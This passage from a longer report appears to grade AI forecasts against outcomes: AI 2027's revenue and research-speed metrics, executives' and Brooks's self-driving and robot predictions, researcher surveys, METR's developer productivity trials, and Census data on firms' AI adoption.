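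OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. Todd notes that the scenario gives the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. That already exceeds the scenario's figure of $55 billion for the end of 2026, so revenue has been running at no less than 1.2 times the scenario's pace.

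Valuation caught up within months. In a reply on Second Thoughts, Lifland judged it about on trend, with private-market prices close to the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026. Companies are revalued mostly when they raise money, so valuation moves in jumps, and a multiplier measured just before a jump will look far too low.

AI's speed-up of research is the most important metric for the scenario, because the story depends on AI accelerating its own development. It is also the hardest to measure, and the 17% is misleading because the authors graded progress from an outdated starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. After a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, they lowered their estimate for early 2025 but kept the old starting point for grading.

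An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose AI 2027 estimated that AI sped up research by 25% in April 2025 and predicted 55% by the end of the year. If the true figure rose from 0% to 30%, it gained the predicted 30 points. But measured from the original 25% estimate, it gained only five points, or 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo described the real error in much the same way, as a line with a similar slope that sits lower than expected. Lifland's reply called it a pace 17% slower than predicted, but that doesn't fit the August update, which describes this metric as far behind the others.

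The error in the starting point should be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount, because a multiplier would slow all the progress forecast after it. Using a multiplier here repeats the mistake of correcting growth when the baseline was wrong, as with AI use at work in LEAP.

Newer evidence suggests that this metric may have caught up too. According to a summary by Globaia (2026), METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Taken at face value, that is a factor of about 1.8 from AI, close to the 1.9 that the scenario gives for the end of 2026. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and it measured one company's progress against a different baseline.

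### One factor for every date

Slowing every forecast in the scenario to 65% of its original pace would have made the revenue forecast much worse. September 2026 was about 17 and a half months after publication, so the adjusted forecast for that month would have been the scenario's figure for March 2026, roughly $22 billion for the largest AI company. The unadjusted forecast of $38 billion was already far below Anthropic's $65 billion.

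Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to date one event, full coding automation, and treated the metrics as rough signs of a shared underlying pace. They didn't propose using the single speed factor to correct the revenue forecast. A single number is reasonable for their purpose because averaging several noisy signs of the same thing is better than trusting one, but this works only if the metrics do share a pace. The range in the table, from 0.17 to 1.16, suggests they don't, although some of the spread comes from measurement problems.

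The authors also put limited weight on the multiplier. In February they made a second adjustment, for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period between coding automation and superintelligence to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In August they calculated that a 75% pace would put a milestone called Automated Coder in mid-2027. An AI system meets that milestone when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This calculation led Kokotajlo to move his own forecast only one month earlier. Most of that forecast came from a model based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding, and he was struck that all three gave similar dates. The authors had chosen many of the model's inputs by judgment and acknowledged that their existing views might have biased those choices.

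Some of the scenario's errors aren't about speed. In the scenario, the leading US company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at two months or less. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no sign that this had happened. Slowing the scenario down would delay those events, but it might be better to remove them.

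### A scenario is not a median forecast

A pace below 1 would be evidence of overoptimism only if the scenario were the authors' median forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the scenario as the authors' most likely single course of events, which came earlier than their medians because AI progress could be delayed by much more than it could be sped up.

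The scenario's model curves reach a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030. On simple scaling, a date in 2030 corresponds to between 34% and 40% of the scenario's pace. The measured pace of 65% is slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median implies. If the measured pace is any guide to the date, applying the scenario's correction to Lifland's median would have moved it later when it should have moved earlier.

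Lifland had already made an adjustment of this kind. The authors' 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he moved his own forecast back to 2030 to allow for possible mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He still adds time to the newer model's dates, but less, because the authors have tested it more thoroughly.

The authors also revised their forecasts as evidence came in. Their median dates moved later during 2025, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved earlier again in the first quarter of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Applying the February multiplier to the authors' current forecasts would therefore correct for an error that the authors have already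 tried to fix.

### What company leaders predicted for 2025

Leaders of AI companies also tend to forecast faster progress than occurs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, marks these three as missed:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
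- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year.
- Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

All three errors are negative, but their sizes are hard to establish. Amodei's forecast could be nearly right for the code that Anthropic's engineers produce and far too high for the world's code. Musk's forecast has no agreed test, so people could dispute it for years. Altman and Musk also hedged, and a forecast that something "might" happen isn't wrong just because it didn't.

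Altman's forecast also shows how much a grade depends on the grader. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AI systems in 2025 would "function more like employees", taking instructions and making substantial changes to code on their own. Altman's forecast counts as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* passage "fairly accurate", partly because Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. They were grading their own scenario, which had also predicted that agents would be unreliable.

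The site's record isn't a fair sample of leaders' forecasts either. It follows what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Five of the 11 it lists have settled, and only one came true, a bet by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the four misses, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, didn't come from a company leader.

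### Todd's rule for leaders' dates

Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, offers the rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18. That is 0.33 to 1 times the forecast pace, so the 65% grade for *AI 2027* falls near the middle. Unlike a single multiplier, the rule makes a forecast date less certain as well as later.

The rule is hard to test on the three forecasts for 2025. It would have extended Amodei's deadline to September 2026, Altman's to about the end of 2027 and Musk's to 2029. A window three times as long as the original will contain many outcomes, so a forecaster could follow the rule for years without learning whether it is right.

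The rule is also based on a short period of fast AI progress and may not hold for longer forecasts. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers that such a system would have to automate AI research fully or almost fully. Counted from early 2025, Todd's rule converts that date to a range from early 2027 to early 2031. The rule also fails for physical machines, since Musk's dates for self-driving cars slipped by many years.

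### Who forecasts and what they forecast

Neither the subject nor the forecaster is enough on its own to determine a correction, as forecasts of AI revenue show. The 2025 survey's median for AI companies' revenue needed to be 1.9 times as high. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for OpenAI and the outcome was $20 billion, so its forecast needed almost no correction. Applying the survey's correction would have raised it to $34 billion.

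On SWE-bench the two groups erred in the same direction, so the subject mattered more there than who made the forecast. Applying the 65% speed factor to LEAP would have lowered the superforecasters' revenue forecast, which was already too low.

There is too little data to estimate a separate correction for every combination of group and subject. The *AI 2027* record has 15 predictions from one team, nearly half of them about computing power, and the leaders' record is a few public remarks without probabilities. Most combinations would have one or two outcomes, and some would have none.

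## Self-driving cars, robots and other physical tasks

Company leaders have made some of their worst forecasts about self-driving cars and robots. The forecasting groups scored so far made very few forecasts about these machines, so the evidence comes mostly from executives' promises, one roboticist's predictions with dates attached, and surveys of AI researchers. The promises of the 2010s were far too optimistic, but in 2026 driverless taxis spread faster than their leading operator had promised.

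### What executives promised

Brooks keeps a chart from 2017 of 20 predictions that major executives made about self-driving cars. In his judgment, none of the 18 predictions for 2025 or earlier had come true by January 2026, even late. Some had been due seven years earlier, so their signed errors were already about −7 years and still growing in magnitude.

The executives' predictions all depended on the same technology, so the 18 misses are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. Brooks also grades strictly. In 2017 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human control, at least within a set area and in suitable weather. Today's driverless taxis call on remote workers when they get stuck, so he doesn't count them. A more lenient grader might mark some of the 18 as late rather than unmet.

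Tesla's promises for 2025 are easier to grade because they included numbers and cities. Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and xAI, set the end of that year as the deadline for all of them.

| Promise for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 500 robotaxis in Austin | Roughly 50 in June 2026 |
| No safety monitors in the cars | Apparently August 2026 in Austin |
| Service in Dallas and Houston | April 2026 |
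| Service in Miami | By September 2026 |
| Service in Phoenix and Las Vegas | Not by September 2026 |

Every promise was too optimistic, but the delays that have ended lasted months, while those for the 2017 predictions lasted many years. The fleet and city promises come from Brooks's scorecard, and the promise about monitors comes from Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). The outcomes come from Engadget, Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) and Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

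Even the date when Tesla removed the monitors is uncertain. Tesla announced in early June that its unsupervised service covered all of Austin. Engadget's August date comes from a volunteer-run tracker, which recorded no monitors on 170 rides in 54 vehicles. Engadget notes that some earlier rides without a visible monitor had remote human drivers.

Tesla also sold buyers software on the prospect that their own cars would work as taxis. In October 2026 it gave the second quarter of 2027 as a possible date for launching unsupervised driving, but only inside the zones of its own taxi network, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Tesla has told owners with an older onboard computer that their cars can't drive unsupervised. Moving the forecast to a later date doesn't correct it for those owners, because their cars would need new hardware.

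### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026), a Greek news report, states that its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026. On those figures, rides doubled about every six and a half months.

At the start of 2026 Waymo operated in five cities and had promised five more by the end of the year. All five were open by March. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, for a total of 14. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas after the same launch. Both counts exceeded the year-end target of ten with four months to spare. A forecaster who had learned from the 2017 chart to distrust company dates would have expected fewer than ten.

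Waymo's growth hasn't been smooth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week, after a sluggish summer. The service is also still small compared with Uber, which completed about 13.5 billion trips worldwide in 2025, or about 260 million a week. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides came to about 0.2% of that.

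By early September, Tesla's cars had driven one million miles without a monitor, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo's. But Tesla had more vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas in November, with 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registration doesn't necessarily mean that a car is carrying passengers.

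More than half of those Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of such a car and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). The Austin rides began in limited areas, so Brooks could still argue that this isn't a realistic deployment, but on a plain reading his forecast was too pessimistic.

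### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks has promised to grade his 2018 predictions every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" some year, and the rest "by" some year or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. When a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has since added a "hemming and hawing" mark for achievements that look like what he described but depend on human helpers the companies didn't disclose.

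| Prediction | No earlier than | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Five cities |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Disputed |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 | None |
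| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | 10.5% in the best quarter |

A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so the forecaster is formally right even if the event never happens. Most of the cautious dates in the table held easily for this reason. When Brooks calls himself too optimistic, he is treating the dates as rough expectations, and the robot forecasts were too optimistic by that standard. He had hoped for a parcel-delivery demonstration by now. He no longer expects anyone to deploy such a robot this decade, and he doubts there will even be a demonstration.

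The disputed entry matters most for adjustment. By January 2025 Waymo offered a service in San Francisco that, as Brooks put it, "looks and feels like" the one he had dated to 2032 or later. He didn't count it, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo chooses the exact pick-up point. If the service counts, he was about eight years too pessimistic, the largest error in the table. If it doesn't, the prediction is still open. Whether his record on taxis calls for earlier dates therefore depends on what "driverless" means.

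His prediction of when Waymo will reach 50 cities is less certain than it seemed in January. He calculated then that Waymo would have ten cities at the end of 2026 and would need five times as many by the end of 2027. It had 14 in early September, so it needs 36 more in 16 months, or 2.25 a month. It had been adding about 1.1 a month, so his date holds unless the pace doubles.

Brooks now says he was also too optimistic in a forecast about software. He had expected companies to deploy, by 2025, a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context.

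### One group of researchers, two kinds of task

Comparing executives' forecasts with Brooks's doesn't separate the effect of the forecaster from the effect of the subject. AI Impacts, a research group, avoids this problem in its surveys by asking the same population of AI researchers, in the same format, when physical and mental tasks will become feasible. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, even if the lab chose not to. This definition excludes the delays that customers, regulators and business plans cause for real products.

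In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked each of 2,778 researchers about four of 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They averaged the researchers' probability distributions and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

| Task | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 |
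| Run a machine-learning study and write a conference-quality paper | 2042 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | By 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with a general-purpose robot | By 2033 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | By 2033 |
| Build a website that processes payments | By 2028 |

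The researchers expected robots to fold laundry long before AI could prove publishable theorems. They expected only six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years, and electrical wiring was the only physical task of the six. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. So they didn't share the view that physical work is especially hard for AI.

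Mathematics has moved much faster than the survey's respondents expected. If OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, their 2050 forecast was 24 years too late. Judging by METR's time horizons, AI can probably build the payment website already, but the survey's strict definition allows no human input after the specifications.

None of the forecast dates for physical tasks has arrived yet. In January 2026 Brooks described the grasping in humanoid robot videos as painfully slow and usually limited to a pinch. That is far slower than a shop employee, but the forecast date for laundry is still seven years away. Robots could manage the 5 km race much sooner than the other physical tasks because it resembles a test score: a clock decides the result, and a company can build a robot only for running. The 2023 survey therefore gives a strong reason to move mathematics forecasts earlier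 but, so far, no reason to move physical ones later.

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a separate sample estimated when various milestones would have a 50% chance of being reached. The median answers were 5.5 years for assembling IKEA furniture, nine for LEGO, and ten each for folding laundry and for a self-driving milestone. The IKEA date, 2025, is the only one of these that has passed. If the milestone meant assembling unfamiliar furniture as a person would, the forecast was probably too early, but only 20 people answered, and a quarter of them said eight years or more. The driving date, 2029, was far more cautious than the dates executives had given two years earlier. Much of the apparent optimism about self-driving cars may therefore have come from the people selling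 them.

Researchers have also revised their forecasts. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the later surveys with one from 2016. The forecast dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare, and for the jobs of truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, but earlier for the job of AI researcher. The surveyed researchers had in effect made a class-specific adjustment, although their dates for all four jobs moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

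Question wording can change forecast dates by more than any of these revisions. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a fixed year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the forecast was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. A correction of five or ten years for physical tasks is of little use if it was estimated from one wording and applied to the other.

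### Why physical machines arrive late

#### Reliability

On a test, a system that solves a third of the problems scores 33%. A taxi has to finish nearly every trip. Suppose a car needs human help with probability $p$ in each mile. The chance that it completes a trip of $n$ miles alone is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Brooks says that people believe today's cars need help every few miles. If that means once in five miles, $p$ is 0.2, and the car completes a five-mile trip alone about 33% of the time. To complete 99% of such trips alone, it would have to need help a hundred times less often, or about once in 500 miles. A forecaster who treats a good demonstration like a test score will expect the service far too soon.

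#### Rare cases

Many of the remaining failures come from rare situations. Brooks once stood in front of a Waymo outside his house to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. The car tried three times to get past. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

Some rare events affect the whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service.

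A single accident can also end a company's plans. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major US city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Forecasts of Cruise's growth made in early 2023 were too high by more than any average of past delays would have predicted.

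#### Regulation and the cost of each city

Federal agencies are investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. California requires a safety driver in Tesla's robotaxis, so the cars carry an employee in San Francisco but run without one in Texas. A forecast that gives one date for the whole country has to average over such differences between states.

Each city also needs workers. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open or to free a stuck car, and others clean and charge the vehicles. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes a profit. Weather adds another cost. In January he noted that Waymo hadn't said when it would serve cities with heavy snow. It opened in Denver in September, so the service hasn't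 yet run through a full winter there.

The cost of adding a city seems to be holding Waymo back less than it did. The company added two cities in 2025 and nine in the first eight months of 2026. Either expansion has become cheaper or Waymo has become more willing to pay for it. In both cases, a forecast correction based on the years of slow expansion would be out of date.

#### Hardware

Robots that handle objects are a harder problem than self-driving cars because the hardware isn't ready. Brooks wrote in 2018 that widely deployed robot hands hadn't improved in 40 years, and he reports very slow progress since. Suction grippers, by contrast, have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles. Humanoid robots operate for only minutes on a battery charge and aren't safe to stand near when they walk. The usual emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors, could make one fall on somebody.

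Manufacturing capacity also limits the number of robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of high-precision gears called reducers currently caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. One company head has forecast humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. If factories produced at the cap from the start of 2026 and sold every robot to a US household, the total would be about 2.5 million by the end of 2030. For the forecast to come true, the cap would have to rise several times over, and people would have to want the robots.

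### Whether physical forecasts are still too high

Forecasts for driverless taxis and household robots now need different corrections. Recent taxi forecasts have missed by less or been too pessimistic. Musk's dates for 2025 slipped by months, Waymo passed its own target early, and Tesla ran a car without a steering wheel sooner than Brooks expected. For robots with hands, even a sceptic's dates passed without the predicted results. Moving all dates for "physical tasks" later would have improved the robot forecasts but made Waymo's 2026 forecast worse.

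A technology that must be very reliable before anyone can sell it may arrive late and then spread quickly. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, growth that Brooks says he didn't foresee. If driverless taxis are following the same course, the downward correction applies to forecasts of the first real service, and forecasts of later growth may need an upward one. However, the evidence for taxis comes from two companies and mostly from one year, and another accident like Cruise's could reverse their growth.

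LEAP's question on the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 is still open, as are the robotics questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's recent waves.

By Waymo's own numbers, its rides grew tenfold in 22 months. If that pace continued, it would reach five million rides a week in early 2028 and 50 million in late 2029. In March 2026 each car was giving about 24 rides a day, assuming a fleet of 3,000. At that rate, 50 million rides a week would take about 300,000 cars, and Waymo had a little over 4,000 in August 2026. Carmakers could build that many cars, though manufacturers could not build that many humanoid robots. Tesla says a planned building at its Berlin factory could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. It is much less certain that Waymo could get enough passengers, permits and remote staff for 300,000 cars by 2030.

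## Productivity, jobs and economic growth

People often use "economic impact" to mean any of four outcomes: how quickly a worker finishes a task, how many firms use AI, how many people an occupation employs, or how fast a country's output grows. AI companies' revenue, which beat the forecasts in the 2025 survey, is separate from all four, because customers can spend heavily on AI before it makes them more productive.

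Forecasts of workers' speed and firms' use of AI resolve within months, so researchers have already scored several of them. One well-known forecast about an occupation has passed its deadline, but the main forecasts of economic growth run to 2030 or later.

### How fast programmers work

In early 2025 METR, the group that measures time horizons, tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. They had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

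Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and paid them more for closer predictions of the result.

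Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In the table, a negative signed error means that AI saved less time than forecast.

| Who estimated | Time saved by AI, estimate | Time saved, measured | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% | −19% | −43 |
| Developers, after the study | 20% | −19% | −39 |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% | −19% | −57 |
| Economists | 39% | −19% | −58 |

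The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers' forecast was 26 points too high. Tasks took almost twice as long as the economists' forecast implied (1.19 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.95). In the same year, AI companies' revenue was 1.9 times the survey forecast, so the economists' forecast and the revenue forecast needed corrections of about the same size in opposite directions.

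The developers understood their own work well. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about AI's effect, and still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The outside experts may have relied too much on earlier experiments, two of which found that AI saved 21% and 56% of the time on artificial coding tasks.

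Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warned against generalising to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The forecasts have resolved, but only for 16 developers using early-2025 tools.

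#### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 47 new developers and ten from the first study. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The researchers consider these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the researchers think its results probably understate the true speed-up. They had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more developers.

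The second trial shows that a correction can quickly become outdated. A forecaster in August 2025 who took the developers' earlier forecast of a 24% saving and subtracted the 43 points by which it had missed would have predicted a 19% slowdown. That prediction misses the returning developers' result by 37 points and the new developers' by 23, while the uncorrected forecast misses by 6 and 20. If the true savings were larger than the trial measured, the correction added even more error.

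#### What workers believe

Surveys are cheaper than trials but much less reliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard.

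Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial that measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. Repeating the survey then would show whether workers' beliefs had changed as they expected, but not whether the gain was real.

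A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot, and because it compares two AI models, it can't resolve a forecast about the gain from using AI over working without it.

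Forecasts for a whole laboratory have instead been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic, though very uncertain, was about two times. A single correction for all forecasts of AI's effect on speed may therefore be too broad, since it would cover both experienced volunteers maintaining old code and a company that builds AI for itself.

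#### From speed to finished work

Faster work on one step may not produce much more finished work. If coding takes a share $c$ of the time needed to deliver a piece of software, and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/k}.$$

If coding takes a third of the time in a job and AI doubles its speed, the whole job goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

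The other steps can also get slower. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found that developers using AI wrote 30% more code, but found no statistically significant rise in completed software. The average time to review a change rose from about seven days to more than ten. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises another study in which developers using AI wrote much more code without releasing as much new software. Someone who forecast the amount of code correctly could still have been far too optimistic about finished products.

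### Firms' plans to use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a survey asking whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The second answer is a forecast that resolves six months later, so this series has resolved far more often than any other economic forecast about AI. The firms are predicting their own decisions, which is easier than predicting what a technology will be able to do.

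Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared firms' expectations of their AI use with their later use from 2023 to 2026. Use grew more slowly than firms expected at first, then faster for a short period, and recently at close to the expected rate. A correction learned in the first period would have made forecasts for the second period worse. The researchers think firms may have learned to judge what they can use AI for, but they want a longer data series before concluding this with confidence.

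| When firms answered | Expected use six months later | Use six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Up by more than a quarter | Up by 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% of firms | In line with expectations |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% of firms | Just over 21% |

The first and third rows come from a summary of that paper by the news site TechInformed, and the second from the Federal Reserve (2026).

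The first row is less certain than it looks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a study of the same survey, found that use rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, an increase of almost half. By that measure, firms in 2023 expected too little growth. The two studies would lead a forecaster to correct in opposite directions, possibly because one averages over quarters and the other compares individual fortnights.

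Even the latest forecast may have been too high or too low, depending on which figure is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses answers from November 2025 to January 2026, puts expected use six months later at 22%. Firms then reported 21%, so that forecast was about a point too high, while the forecast in the table was slightly too low. Both were more accurate than assuming that use would stay at 18% of firms. Raising either forecast by 20%, which would have improved several of LEAP's forecasts, would have given 24% to 26% and made it less accurate.

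The next round of forecasts also looks close to actual use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By early October, use had reached at least 21% in every size group and 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees.

#### When the question changes

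In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Firms that used AI only in marketing or administration could now answer yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows that measured use jumped from about 10% to 17% without a sudden surge in actual use.

A mid-2025 forecast that 10% of firms would use AI at the end of the year would have been right under the old question but would look seven points too low under the new one. Multiplying later forecasts by 1.7 to correct this apparent error would build the change of wording into all of them. The six-month forecasts in the table avoid this problem because the wording didn't change between the forecast and the outcome.

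The wording changed again after an executive order. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that on 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". If the new name confuses some firms, forecasts from spring 2026 that come due after that date could look wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

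Other surveys report very different levels of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises measured use from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. A forecast of "business adoption" can't be scored unless the forecaster names the survey, the question and the weighting.

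Forecast errors also differed by industry. In late 2025, finance firms and professional, scientific and technical firms expected less growth in their use of AI than they reported by the second quarter of 2026. The national forecast was still nearly right, another case in which industry errors do not show up in the national total.

### Radiologists and young workers

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would obviously do better than they could. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger, which uses AI models to check some of its verdicts, grades the forecast as missed because the workforce grew and a shortage persists.

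The remark combines a prediction about software with advice about jobs. The headcount is good evidence against the advice, at least so far, but it can't show whether software read scans better than radiologists by 2021. A forecaster could be right about the software and wrong about the jobs if hospitals order more scans or radiologists do much besides reading them. A correction based on the headcount should therefore apply to forecasts of jobs, not of how well AI reads images.

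The size of that correction is unclear because Hinton gave no number. If he meant that demand would start to fall by 2021, the error is negative and the outcome still hadn't occurred by 2023. One scientist's remark also can't establish a typical error for every occupation. Software that reads scans is only one kind of AI, and the language models that appeared after 2022 affect other jobs.

Those other jobs may already be changing. In a review of the evidence, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe four studies that partly conflict:

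- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other groups since generative AI spread. Wages in those occupations rose.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.
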